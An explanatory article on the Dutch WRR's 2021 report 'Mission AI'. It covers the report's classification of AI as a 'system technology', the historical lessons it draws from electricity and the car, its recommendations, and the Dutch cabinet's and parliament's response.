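# AI as a "system technology": the Dutch WRR report Mission AI (2021)

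## What did the WRR mean by calling AI a system technology?

A system technology works only as part of a wider technical system and, as it spreads, changes many of the systems a society runs on. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, after its Dutch name) gave the term this meaning in *Opgave ai*, its November 2021 report to the Dutch government on artificial intelligence (AI). In the report, Prins, Sheikh and colleagues classed AI with the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. They derived five tasks for government and society from the history of those four technologies, and based a set of recommendations on the tasks. The tasks depend on the classification, because we could learn little about AI from the history of electricity if the two were different kinds of technology.

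### Where the report came from

The WRR is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that cut across policy fields. It started provisionally in 1972 and has had a legal basis since 1976. Its members are university professors, and it sets its own work programme, but the government requested *Mission AI*. The State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate submitted the request on behalf of the cabinet on 11 June 2018, as the minister later told parliament (Blok (2021), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). Thirteen members of the government from nine ministries backed the request, according to oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*, an interview with the WRR's chair, Corien Prins.

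The cabinet wanted to know how AI would affect "public values", meaning goods such as privacy, safety and equal treatment that the state is supposed to protect. It hoped AI would help predict crime and health risks and keep pupils from dropping out of school. It worried about discrimination, about systems that steer citizens' behaviour, and about whether anyone could check and correct those systems. These hopes and worries appear in the WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), the record of a kick-off meeting that October. More than seventy people attended, including the prime minister for the first part.

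Mission AI bases its advice on a history of comparable technologies rather than on the more obvious choice, a list of the values at risk with a remedy for each. AI had only begun to spread, so any list would be provisional. AI can also be used almost anywhere, so it can affect almost any value. In a hospital it affects whatever matters in hospitals, and in traffic whatever matters on the road. Technologies also change the values themselves, as the car changed what people expected of freedom and privacy. Mission AI therefore starts from the kind of technology AI is. It classifies AI as a "system technology", which lets it draw on the history of earlier technologies of that kind.

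Prins, a professor of law at Tilburg, was the council member responsible for the project. Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated it, and Eline de Jong, Monique Steijns and Mark Bovens wrote the report with them. They studied academic literature and policy documents, drew on five working papers (including one by Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of Freedomlab on the economic concept discussed below) and interviewed more than 170 outside experts. Six outside readers, including the AI researcher Luc Steels and the innovation scholar Koen Frenken, commented on the text near the end. A large share of the interviewees came from Dutch ministries, regulators and other public bodies. Far fewer were machine-learning researchers, though Max Welling and Pedro Domingos were among them. The sample was reasonable for studying how to govern a technology but thinner for judging where the technology was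 heading.

An English edition, *Mission AI* by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, followed in January 2023 in an open-access Springer series. They adapted the 2021 text for foreign readers but did not update it. The Dutch introduction names ASML, Philips, ING and Schiphol as companies that use AI, while the English one names Siemens, ASML, Airbus and Spotify and omits the quotation from the government's request. The language model in the introduction is still GPT-3, from 2020, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before the book came out.

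### What the WRR counted as AI

Mission AI uses an EU definition, under which a system counts as AI if it behaves intelligently by examining its surroundings and acting, with "some degree of autonomy", to achieve particular goals. The WRR considered several other definitions before choosing this one. Defining AI as algorithms would include pocket calculators and cookbooks, while requiring the whole of human intelligence would exclude every system that existed in 2021 and leave the WRR with nothing to advise on.

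*Mission AI* credits its short definition of AI to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *A definition of AI* (2018) uses that definition, taken from a Commission paper of April 2018, only as a starting point. It ends with a longer, more technical definition about systems that perceive their surroundings, interpret data, reason about it and decide on the best action. The WRR kept the short version because it wanted an open definition. Many government systems ran on older techniques, such as fixed logical rules, and caused much the same problems as newer ones. A definition tied to deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, would have excluded these older systems.

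The other reason for openness is that people keep changing their minds about what counts as AI. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of intelligence, and when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators saw a huge breakthrough. Afterwards people came to see chess as a calculation with clear rules. Once a computer can do something, people stop regarding it as intelligence, which the writer Pamela McCorduck calls the "AI effect".

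Mission AI partly admits the drawback of an open definition. It criticises the phrase "some degree of autonomy" as vague, and says definitions of this general type are so broad that one of them fits a thermostat. It then adopts a definition of this type that includes the same phrase. The inconsistency does little harm to the main argument, because the comparison with electricity depends on how widely AI techniques spread and hardly at all on exactly which techniques count as AI.

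The AI that the WRR classified as a system technology was a collection of specialised tools. Mission AI describes every existing application as "narrow", meaning good at one kind of task, and treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, as a distant prospect. Its evidence on timing includes interviews that the author Martin Ford published in 2018. Ford asked 23 experts for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, and the average answer was 2099.

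### The economists' three criteria

Economists have long argued that a few large technologies drive whole eras of growth. Joseph Schumpeter attributed long waves of faster and slower growth to new sets of technologies, whose effect gradually wears off. Simon Kuznets spoke of "epochal innovations" when he accepted the Nobel Prize in 1971. Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, each with its own way of organizing work.

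The version that the WRR used comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the general-purpose technology in a paper of 1992. A lawnmower or a toaster has one use. A general-purpose technology has countless uses, and it meets three conditions:

1. It is pervasive: many sectors, production processes and products use it.
2. It has great scope for technical improvement, so that it keeps getting cheaper and more efficient.
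3. It prompts "innovational complementarities". Firms that use the technology invent new things around it, and productivity rises across the economy.

The last condition matters most economically. A better electric motor has some value on its own, but it becomes much more valuable once factory owners redesign their machines to use it, and those redesigns make it profitable to improve the motor again.

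Economists have never agreed on which technologies qualify. Some recognize only a handful, others include technologies as old as bronze forging and the domestication of livestock, and one count of the literature found twenty-eight. The printing press is hard to classify because it changed society radically but had only one kind of use. The steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology are the most widely accepted.

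Sheikh and colleagues then test AI against each condition in about a page. For pervasiveness, they cite uses in manufacturing, agriculture, public services, entertainment, finance and medicine, and conclude that AI is "well on the way" to pervading society. These examples don't measure how many firms or offices used AI, or for how much of their work. They do show that AI had varied uses, which is the more important half of the condition for a young technology.

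Mission AI cites Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, as evidence of technical improvement, along with new techniques and recent milestones. This evidence is strong, but part of it concerns the chips AI depends on, and the passage gives no figures for the cost of AI itself.

Prins and colleagues concede that proof of complementary innovation is missing, but the Dutch and English editions differ on what remains unproven. In the Dutch text, they write that some examples point to higher productivity but that it is too early to show this convincingly. According to the English text, AI is too young for anyone to demonstrate "the existence of complementary innovations". This is a much larger concession, since new products and working methods built around AI are easier to find than a rise in national productivity, but it may only be a translation error.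 Both editions instead cite forecasts of large productivity gains over the following decade from Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which all sell advice to companies that are adopting AI.

Mission AI concludes that AI satisfies all three criteria, but its evidence supports only two, and the third was an expectation. That is perhaps the most anyone could have said in 2021, because a technology's effect on productivity appears late. An observer in the early years of electric power would have been in the same position. The classification is therefore partly a prediction, which later figures can support or undermine.

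### Why the authors wanted another term

Sheikh and colleagues find that AI fits the economists' concept of a general-purpose technology, but they drop that term. One reason is that the literature on general-purpose technologies is mostly about growth. Researchers try to measure how much a technology adds to output, which requires complicated models and produces long disputes over whether there is any effect. The WRR wanted to study qualitative changes: who gains power over whom, how work and public services change, and what rules a society comes to need.

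Sheikh and colleagues also wanted to avoid arguments over how to divide the history of technology into periods. Perez counts five clusters of technologies, the business historian Alfred Chandler three industrial revolutions, Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum four, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee two "machine ages", often with exact start and end dates. Sheikh and colleagues instead look for general patterns and say that they draw on history "pragmatically". They add that history need not repeat itself and that technology does not determine what a society becomes. Their approach avoids many sterile disputes, but it gives them no rule for deciding which historical episodes count, so readers have to judge each parallel separately.

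The WRR's remaining reason for preferring "system technology" is that "general-purpose" emphasizes the number of things a technology can do, while the WRR wanted to emphasize systems, in two senses of the word.

In the technical sense, a system technology is itself a system of parts. Electricity is useless without generators, cables and batteries, and AI is useless without data and hardware. In the oncologie.nu interview, Prins applied this to health care, saying that AI works there only if the data it needs are uniform, accessible and good enough.

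In the social sense, a system technology affects the systems and processes that make up a society. Electricity allowed factories to arrange production differently, and electric appliances in the home changed the position of women. These changes came through a long process of adaptation, trial and negotiation, which the WRR calls societal embedding. If AI were a single product, a group of experts or one or two ministries could look after it, but Prins and colleagues say explicitly that this is not enough for a system technology.

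Sheikh and colleagues define a system technology by the same three characteristics the economists used: pervasiveness, technical improvement and innovational complementarities. Their four precedents are also nearly the same four on which economists already agreed. Neither sense of "system" appears among the criteria, so the new term changes what they examine after classifying a technology, but not how they classify it. In the summary of the Dutch edition, the test is slightly weaker, because a system technology only has to make complementary innovation "possible". AI could meet that test in 2021 without any proof of higher productivity.

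### How AI resembles and differs from the earlier cases

Of the system technologies they compare, Sheikh and colleagues find electricity the most similar to AI. People use AI, like electricity, only through a product or service, whereas an engine is a tangible object. They use AI through a watch or thermostat, for example, as they use electricity through a lamp or radio. Researchers also pursued both AI and electricity out of curiosity, long before anyone knew which uses would make money, while the builders of the internal combustion engine had uses in mind from the start.

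The state's role is harder to classify. *Mission AI* puts AI nearer to biotechnology than to space technology, where governments led from the beginning. The American defence research agency DARPA did pay for much early work on AI, but the research was fundamental, and military uses are only a small part of what AI can do. Innovation in AI was more scattered than in biotechnology, where most developers belong to large laboratories, often academic ones. *Mission AI* infers from this that AI researchers would find it harder to set universal standards for themselves.

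Most of the differences they list concern the world the technology enters. The steam engine developed in Britain under a government that largely left industry alone, and the car under governments that followed Keynes and steered the economy. AI emerged when there was considerable resistance to such steering. It also arrives in a more democratic world. Factory workers in the Industrial Revolution were mostly struggling to make ends meet and had little say, while citizens' groups, academics, journalists and organized employees can now intervene early. Trajtenberg calls one result the "democratization of expectations": people are less willing to bear the costs of technological change and expect a larger share of the gains.

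The world is also more globalized. Trade agreements, human rights treaties and technical standards already apply to AI, and some of the international bodies that maintain such standards were created because of earlier system technologies. Scientists, who were barely organized in the age of steam, now have professional associations and codes of conduct. So governments have more allies and more constraints in dealing with AI than their predecessors had with the railways.

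Mission AI also describes, more tentatively, what is new in how AI itself works. Digital products are never finished, because their makers keep changing them through updates after the sale. Much of the technology is hidden from the user in layers of software, networks and data centres, which makes it hard to see who depends on whom. And AI can act on other technologies with no person in between. Here the report draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A car's brake acts on another technology, the wheel, but a driver has to press the pedal. In a self-driving car, the control system applies the brake without a driver. Traffic fines can work in the same way, when a camera photographs a speeding car and the system sends a penalty notice to the registered keeper.

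This independence distinguishes AI less clearly than it seems to. The traffic camera needs no AI, and James Watt's governor was already regulating the speed of steam engines in the eighteenth century without anyone adjusting the valve. By 2021, people could hand over a different kind of decision. A governor keeps one quantity steady, while the control system of a self-driving car has to judge whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and if it judges wrongly there is no driver to blame. Mission AI therefore connects this independence with human control, responsibility and legal liability.

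## What tasks for the state does the report draw from electricity and the car?

Sheikh and colleagues draw four general lessons from the history of earlier system technologies about why a government should prepare for AI before anyone knows what AI will do. They also draw five tasks, which describe what the government should prepare for.

### Four lessons

Embedding a technology in society takes decades. Shops had barcode scanners in the mid-1970s, but firms along the whole production chain took another thirty years to make the changes that general use required. Technologies now spread around the world faster, but Sheikh and colleagues doubt that trust and working habits change any faster. They think enthusiasts who expected self-driving cars within a few years underestimated how long embedding takes, while sceptics mistook a normal delay for failure.

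Nobody can foresee the effects either. Some early motorists believed that the thin air they breathed at speed was good for the lungs. Thomas Edison meant his "talking machine" for office dictation, not for music. Many people expected the car to make cities cleaner by replacing horses, whose dung stank and spread disease. The car did reduce the dung, but it brought pollution of its own.

A technology this unpredictable can affect any public value, which is why the WRR prefers tasks to a list of values. A government that drew up such a list for the car in 1900 would probably have counted cleaner air as a gain, and it would have missed the power that traffic policing later gave the state over private life. A task such as deciding who gets a say in the use of the technology would have remained relevant throughout. The WRR still lists the values at risk under each task. The tasks also give a government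 no way to choose between conflicting values, and the WRR leaves that choice to political debate.

The remaining lesson is that strict regulation need not hinder commercial success. Before governments inspected food, producers whitened milk with chalk and diluted it with dirty water, which spread typhoid and tuberculosis. Inspection made factory food safer to buy. Similarly, insurance, driving tests and seatbelts made people more willing to travel by car. These cases don't show that the rules caused the success, because the car was already popular before most of its safety rules existed.

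The WRR makes two recommendations for each of the five tasks and a final one about how government is organized. The Dutch government arranged its reply under the same five headings.

### Demystification: what are we talking about?

Electricity attracted myths because it was invisible and seemed able to do almost anything. Edison, who sold direct current, tried to make the public afraid of the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse. He experimented on a dog to show that alternating current could kill, and he campaigned for its use in the electric chair so that people would associate it with death. In 1889 a magazine combined "electro" and "execution" into "electrocution". Companies also exaggerated the benefits of electricity. General Electric (GE) advertised its appliances in 1917 as "electric servants" that worked without complaint.

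Sheikh and colleagues infer that inflated hopes end in disappointment and that inflated fears lead people to reject something useful. Edison's campaign is weak evidence for the second claim, because alternating current became the standard for power grids anyway. Genetically modified crops are better evidence, because Europe rejected them at a time when mobile phones met little resistance anywhere. The report's list of myths about AI includes the beliefs that it is objective, that it is an unfathomable "black box" and that it might one day surpass people and turn against them.

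A government has little control over what people believe, so the WRR concentrates on how the government itself behaves. Its first recommendation is to make learning about AI an explicit goal of government work. The WRR saw Dutch authorities alternate between embracing technology too quickly and distrusting it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the government announced a contact-tracing app without asking what it would add, and then held a competition in which no entry met the conditions. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, officials became wary of algorithms in general. The WRR recommends small projects, short evaluation cycles and explicit room for mistakes.

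The WRR also wants agencies to be free to experiment without immediately having to answer to parliament. This is the least comfortable part of the advice, because the scandal had just shown what can happen when nobody looks critically at a system's results. The WRR requires that experiments not harm public values, but an agency may discover the harm only by running the experiment.

The second recommendation is to improve the public's "AI literacy", starting with algorithm registers. Amsterdam already had one, which covered parking enforcement, reports of nuisance, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. For each algorithm, it described the training data, how officials used the output and the measures against bias. The WRR thinks a register is only useful if people discuss its contents and officials act on the problems they find, so it wants periodic reviews. It also asks the government to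 choose names more carefully, since the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI was originally called "Black Box".

### Contextualization: how will it work?

Many people in the early twentieth century doubted that cars would ever be practical, because they needed roads, fuel and spare parts, while a horse could cross unprepared ground. In the United States, federal road laws of 1916 and 1921 did much to create the conditions cars needed. Sheikh and colleagues use Floridi's term "enveloping" for adapting an environment to a technology. Factory owners also had to rearrange their buildings to make room for power cables, which helps explain why electricity raised productivity so late.

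Besides data and hardware, AI often needs surroundings that it can "read". A self-driving car works better on a road with suitable markings, or on an industrial estate with little unpredictable traffic. The state cannot adapt every sector in this way, and the WRR doesn't trust the market to do it everywhere. Its third recommendation is therefore that the Netherlands choose a "national AI identity", a set of fields in which the country is strong, such as horticulture and logistics, or in which the state has a special responsibility, such as health care. The government would find out what each field needs and use its own purchasing to support it.

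The American road laws are only a partial precedent for favouring certain sectors. Roads serve drivers in every trade, so the example better supports general infrastructure. The argument for choosing sectors is reasonable, but it rests on a small country's limited means rather than on history.

The fourth recommendation concerns the people who use AI at work. A Dutch police system for predicting crime sent officers to prevent car theft in public parks, where there are no cars, because thefts tend to happen where people gather. An officer can easily correct a mistake like that, but people who are used to a system being right tend to stop questioning it, especially under pressure, a tendency known as automation bias. Requiring a human to take the final decision then offers little protection.

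The WRR proposes training and certification, possibly in the form of an AI licence, for people who work actively with AI or are responsible for its use. It compares them to electricians. Everyone uses electricity, but only people who work on the wiring need a certificate. The WRR leaves open whether the licence should be compulsory, and whether the developer, the organization or the individual user should hold it.

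### Engagement: who should be involved?

When cars were still a luxury, their owners began to push pedestrians, riders and market traders off the roadway. The first fatal accidents led to protests, but in the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were mainly for motor vehicles. Children learned to look out for cars, and crossing a junction diagonally became an offence. In the Netherlands, other road users later regained some of the space. An activist engineer invented the speed hump in 1970, and a few years later the government approved the *woonerf*, a residential zone where pedestrians have priority.

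Sheikh and colleagues see the same order of events in other cases. Large companies and governments have the money to adopt a new technology early, so at first it strengthens those who are already powerful. Other groups organize later, after much has been settled. The WRR's fifth recommendation is to help civil society organizations catch up on AI. Digital-rights groups such as Bits of Freedom already knew AI well in 2021. Most trade unions, patients' groups and tenants' associations did not, although their members were likely to encounter it at work or in decisions about them. The WRR suggests grants, training and early consultation, and wants works councils to pay more attention to AI that monitors staff.

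Its sixth recommendation is to organize feedback between a system's developers, its users and the people it affects. For a medical system, these would be the software company, the doctor and the patient. Feedback can be hard to get. An employer who screens applicants with an algorithm never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done the job. A school that uses an algorithm to place pupils has to wait years for the results, and if a pupil does better than predicted, the algorithm may have been wrong or the pupil may have worked harder. The WRR still wants to make feedback compulsory for AI in government, and blames the childcare benefits scandal partly on the lack of it.

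### Regulation: what frameworks do we need?

Before the First World War, GE and Westinghouse dominated the American electricity industry, and Siemens and AEG were their European counterparts. In 1903 the head of AEG agreed with GE to divide the world market. Such firms have often argued that the market would solve its own problems. Governments intervened more as people came to depend on the technology, breaking up some monopolies and imposing conditions on others. The WRR infers from this pattern that the state's role in AI will grow too.

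It is much harder to say when the state should act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the problems are clear, companies, investments and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

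Britain's nineteenth-century Red Flag Acts show how early regulation can go wrong. They required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any mechanical vehicle on a public road. That made the roads safer but took away the vehicle's main advantage, its speed. The internet shows the opposite danger. Its designers favoured openness and paid too little attention to security, and correcting this now would mean rebuilding large parts of it.

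Sheikh and colleagues consider the dilemma real but too simple. Companies, technical standards and users also steer a technology, and there is usually a period when its problems are visible but its design is not yet fixed. Around 1900, for example, electric and petrol cars were still competing. This period ends with "closure", when one design becomes the norm and people stop discussing the alternatives. Sheikh and colleagues advise governments to begin with flexible instruments, such as guidelines and experimental laws, and to make the rules more binding as they learn. But they offer no test for how close closure is, and it is much easier to recognize afterwards than at the time.

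Their fullest example of gradual regulation is the Dutch law on cars:

- In 1957 the government introduced the first urban speed limit.
- In 1974 it added speed limits on motorways.
- In 1975 it made seatbelts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers.
- In 1982 it required regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles.
- In 1992 it extended the seatbelt rule to the other passengers.

The urban limit protects people outside the car, the seatbelt protects those inside it, and the roadworthiness test catches defects that appear after the sale. Nobody could have written all these rules in 1920, when the Netherlands had no motorways and few people had cars. Sheikh and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a learning process. This fits the motorway limit, which they connect with the dangers of growing traffic, but it fits the seatbelt rules less well. A belt protects a passenger in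 the back for much the same reason as one in the front, so the seventeen years between the two rules seem to be due more to slow politics than to slow learning. The example supports regulating in steps, but it doesn't show that the steps had to be so far apart.

Sheikh and colleagues use the example of electricity to argue that AI should mostly be supervised by bodies that know the sector concerned, such as the health inspectorate for medical AI. A few rules, such as those on voltage and cabling, apply to electricity in general, but most concern particular uses, from factories and escalators to toothbrushes. The uses of AI are equally varied, and so are the risks. A self-driving car that misreads its sensors can kill someone, while a system that wrongly tells a fine-collection officer to phone someone who owes nothing does little harm.

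For the same reason, the WRR thought it premature to create a single "algorithm authority". Such a body would need thorough knowledge of fields as different as health care, transport and defence. It would take a long time to set up and might duplicate the work of existing regulators. The WRR didn't rule it out for later, when it might be clearer which problems the sectors share. The Netherlands would still need a central supervisor, because the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would oblige each member state to designate one as a contact point.

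Two of the report's recommendations follow from this comparison. The seventh recommendation is to draw up a broad legislative agenda for the "digital living environment", the digital surroundings in which people live and work. Electricity and the car had forced governments to plan the physical environment as a whole, and the WRR wanted similar planning for the digital environment. It cited as a model a 1998 Dutch policy paper on legislation for the "information superhighway", which set out goals, principles, instruments and a plan of action.

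The eighth recommendation is to use legislation against three developments that rules about AI systems alone would not stop: mass surveillance and data collection, the public sector's dependence on private suppliers, and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Proposed measures include stricter competition law and, where necessary, digital facilities that the government builds itself.

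### Positioning: how do we relate to other countries?

Sheikh and colleagues accept that a system technology can make a country richer and militarily stronger, but they deny that any country can secure a permanent lead by monopolizing one. Britain did most of the development of the steam engine, for example, but an engine developed by the American George Corliss later took over the British market. Governments are still encouraged to treat new technology as a race, and to try to keep it for themselves, by episodes such as Prussia's defeat of France in the war of 1870 and 1871, which railways helped bring about.

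They add that attempts at monopoly often backfire. When the United States restricted satellite exports out of fear of Chinese espionage, foreign companies looked for other suppliers, and the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. The strictest controls came only at the end of that period, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Encryption is a stronger example. American companies could export only weak encryption products, which put them at a disadvantage abroad, and the government ended the controls around 2000.

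The ninth recommendation is to strengthen the Dutch economy through "AI diplomacy", mainly within the EU. The WRR had in mind shared cloud services, a more active part in setting technical standards, and joint research modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It warned that China was trying to get its own standards accepted internationally.

The tenth recommendation is to build up the knowledge needed to defend the country in the age of AI. The WRR considered deepfakes, targeted disinformation and the trade in surveillance technology as well as autonomous weapons. It wanted the Netherlands to keep out the tools of "digital dictatorship" and to stop Dutch companies from selling such tools to authoritarian governments.

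### The coordination centre

As cars spread, the Dutch state acquired new organizations as well as new rules. The public works agency Rijkswaterstaat took charge of the motorways, one new body registered vehicles, and another examined drivers. The WRR expected AI to require a similar "policy infrastructure", and its final recommendation was to start with a coordination centre. This was Prins and colleagues' answer to the cabinet, which had asked whether its existing instruments were adequate. Many officials were dealing with AI without knowing much about it, and ministries and regulators had no regular way of learning from one another.

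The centre would bring government organizations together and be a contact point for the EU. It would keep track of AI projects inside and outside government and publish an annual survey, which parliament would discuss. It would also help carry out the other recommendations, for instance by developing an AI licence for civil servants. In a presentation to the parliamentary committee on digital affairs, Prins and colleagues added that the centre would also bring new developments to politicians' attention.

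The centre would have no power to make policy, at least at first. It would be independent but fall under one or more ministries, and a council of outside experts would advise it. The WRR left the details open. A weakness of this arrangement is that a body that can only collect and share knowledge depends on ministries being willing to cooperate and act on its findings.

The report proposed a ministerial subcommittee to discuss AI and other digital questions that cut across departments. The subcommittee would have the authority to act on the centre's knowledge. On its own, the centre could tell the government that a problem was urgent but could not make any minister deal with it.

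## What did Dutch policy do with the report?

The Dutch cabinet accepted the WRR's claim that AI is a system technology and agreed with most of its advice, but made few new decisions. It promised an algorithm register, which parliament had already discussed before the WRR published its report. It did not set up the coordination centre that the WRR had wanted as a first step.

Stef Blok, the minister for economic affairs in an outgoing cabinet, sent the report to parliament in December 2021 and left the response to the next cabinet. Six members of that cabinet signed the response ten months later, on 7 October 2022. They gave their general opinion in a letter, the Dutch cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), and responded to the recommendations one by one in an eighteen-page annex, the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*.

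In the letter, the ministers agreed that AI is no "ordinary" technology and that no single ministry could handle it. They were more interested in growth than the WRR had been, and their short summary of the report included a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to 1.4 percent of GDP a year. They also stressed that AI's influence on public values is not only negative. Accepting the term "system technology" committed them to little, since people who agree that AI resembles electricity can still disagree about what the state should do.

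### Agreement and decisions

The Dutch cabinet seldom contradicted the WRR. The table separates what it agreed with from what it undertook to do.

| The WRR's recommendation | The cabinet's opinion | What the cabinet undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make learning about AI a goal of government | Agreed | Continued existing training and small pilot projects |
| 2. Improve AI literacy, starting with algorithm registers | Agreed | A register, eventually compulsory for government bodies, and €2 million a year for digital skills |
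| 3. Choose a national AI identity | Declined to choose fields | Continued to fund knowledge that many sectors can use |
| 4. Train and certify people who work with AI | Agreed that the interaction between people and AI needs attention | No licence; expected EU standards to define suitable training |
| 5. Help civil society organizations catch up | Gave no explicit verdict | Listed existing courses and networks |
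| 6. Organize feedback between developers, users and those affected | Agreed | Relied on the draft EU AI Act and a 2021 guideline |
| 7. Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Agreed that the state should steer | Saw no use in broad choices about regulation in advance |
| 8. Legislate against surveillance, dependence and concentrated power | Agreed with the analysis | Left most of the work to EU law |
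| 9. Practise AI diplomacy | Agreed | Continued its partnerships and explored better coordination |
| 10. Defend the country in the age of AI | Recognized the risks | Relied on export controls and investment screening |
| 11. Set up a coordination centre and a ministerial subcommittee | Saw value in more coordination | A committee of civil servants with three supporting activities |

The register was the clearest commitment. It would contain at least the high-risk algorithms. Each public body would be responsible for its own entries, and the state would bring them together in one place. An entry would explain, among other things, an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. In a footnote to this promise, the ministers cited a paper from the parliamentary year 2020–21, which ended before the WRR published its report. The WRR therefore supported an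 existing plan, though it may have made the plan harder to drop.

The ministers defended their refusal to choose an AI identity with the WRR's own premise that AI has very broad effects. They argued that it therefore makes more sense to invest in knowledge that is useful everywhere. This is a fair reply if AI is comparable to electricity, which is useful in every sector. It doesn't answer the WRR's other argument, that a small country cannot adapt every sector to AI at once. In practice, the cabinet's funding was still somewhat selective. The programmes it funded concentrated on data sharing, research and skills, but applied them in fields such as energy, health care, logistics and the technical industry. The ministers also redefined "AI identity" as a matter of values rather than a choice of sectors. For them its core was "human-centred AI", meaning AI that is transparent, explainable and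 free of discrimination.

The ministers argued that the right regulatory instrument depends on the context, so it made no sense to decide in advance how to regulate. This did not fully answer the WRR, which had said much the same about instruments and whose legislative agenda was meant to establish first what kind of digital environment the country wanted. On that question, the ministers referred to a March 2022 letter setting out government-wide aims for digital policy. They also thought the legal foundations were sound, and repeated a November 2020 conclusion that the general framework was broadly adequate for algorithms.

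The WRR had wanted to make feedback compulsory for all AI in government. The cabinet's answer relied heavily on EU legislation. According to the ministers, the draft AI Act would require feedback between the developer of a high-risk system, its user and the citizens concerned. But the duties they described applied only to developers, who must explain the system to users, and to users, who must report risks back. The ministers cited no obligation to involve citizens, though they gave examples of agencies that did so. The agency that pays state pensions, for instance, consulted panels of about 250 people on its algorithms.

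The ministers also relied on the EU to address the power of technology companies. They "fully" endorsed the view that limiting commercial surveillance requires changing relations in the digital market, then listed EU laws and proposals on platforms, competition and data. Acting through the EU was reasonable, because a small country has little power over companies of that size. But the Netherlands would have had most of these rules without the WRR report.

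### A committee instead of a centre

The Dutch cabinet never wrote "no" to the coordination centre. On the last page of the annex, it offered the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, a committee of senior civil servants from nearly all ministries, which had started that summer. The committee would prepare advice on digital questions for the existing ministerial subcommittees and the full cabinet. Three activities specific to AI would support it:

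- regular meetings of all ministries, to exchange knowledge about AI;
- contact with implementing agencies, regulators and outside parties, to collect information and warnings;
- an overview of relevant research and policy initiatives.

These tasks are close to what the WRR intended for the centre. They are the best candidate for a direct effect of the report, since the ministers presented them as a way to put the coordination it had advised into practice. But several parts of the WRR's design were missing. The committee was not independent, it had no council of outside experts, and nobody promised an annual survey of AI for parliament to discuss. The cabinet also did not create a new ministerial subcommittee, though its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, coordinated the main lines of policy.

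### The debate and the vote

Four members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, discussed the reply with two cabinet members on 25 January 2023. ChatGPT had come out eight weeks earlier, after the cabinet had replied, and all four MPs brought it up. Van Huffelen read out ChatGPT's answer to a question about a regulator's budget and remarked that the answer had no content at all. She was more worried about social media algorithms, because it was much less clear how they worked.

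The sharpest critic in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) was Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, then an opposition party. She called the reply window dressing. She had expected a plan with dates, but said nearly every recommendation had met with a phrase such as "we are working on it" or "Brussels decides that". When Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the governing party D66 mentioned the register and the new algorithm supervisor, Van Weerdenburg conceded that these counted as real action. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, the largest governing party, had wanted to know why the cabinet did so little AI diplomacy. She changed her mind halfway through the minister's list of what it was already doing, and was satisfied.

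Van Weerdenburg also looked into the €2 million a year for digital skills, which the cabinet had presented as a response to the WRR's advice on demystification. She said it was the existing budget for people who cannot use a computer. Van Huffelen did not dispute this, but replied that four to five million people in the Netherlands struggled to take part in the digital world, that skills were part of understanding AI, and that much more was needed. That is true, but learning basic skills such as applying for a benefit online does not teach people much about AI.

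The debate filled in some details of the decisions:

- **The register.** It was already online, but a legal duty to use it could come in 2024 at the earliest, because its definitions had to fit the AI Act. For some algorithms used in law enforcement and defence, the public would learn that they existed but not exactly how they worked. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks, an opposition party, objected that citizens' rights were most at risk there. Van Huffelen answered that the supervisor would always have access.
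- **The supervisor.** This was a new directorate at the Dutch data protection authority, with €1 million for 2023 and €3.6 million for the year after. The WRR had thought a single algorithm authority premature. The directorate was a compromise, because it was to coordinate the work of other regulators, who would go on supervising their own sectors.
- **Certification.** The Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 companies, universities, public bodies and civil society organizations, was developing a certificate for professionals who use AI or make decisions about it. The state itself was not preparing the AI licence that the WRR had suggested.

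The minister for economic affairs, Micky Adriaansens, now said explicitly that the cabinet thought the coordination centre unnecessary, because the committee of civil servants, the AI Coalition and the new directorate already did the coordinating. She agreed with the WRR's goal but said a centre was only a means to it. Her strongest argument was that when a cabinet moves a task outside its own organization, it also moves the responsibility for it. Van Weerdenburg replied that parliament could not see what happened in internal meetings and would have to rely on the ministers' own letters.

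Van Weerdenburg had the stronger argument. The centre that the WRR proposed would have had no power to make policy, so ministers would have kept their responsibility. The AI Coalition was a poor substitute because the cabinet had described its purpose as speeding up AI development in the Netherlands, which made it not an obvious choice for warning a minister that a system was going wrong. But ministries could easily have ignored a centre without powers.

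Two months later, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023), in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, asked the government to adopt and carry out the recommendation. In the plenary debate of 28 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Adriaansens again endorsed the aim but advised against the motion. She promised to monitor whether the existing structure worked. Van Weerdenburg said the existing organizations could form the centre, as long as someone was responsible for keeping pressure on the minister.

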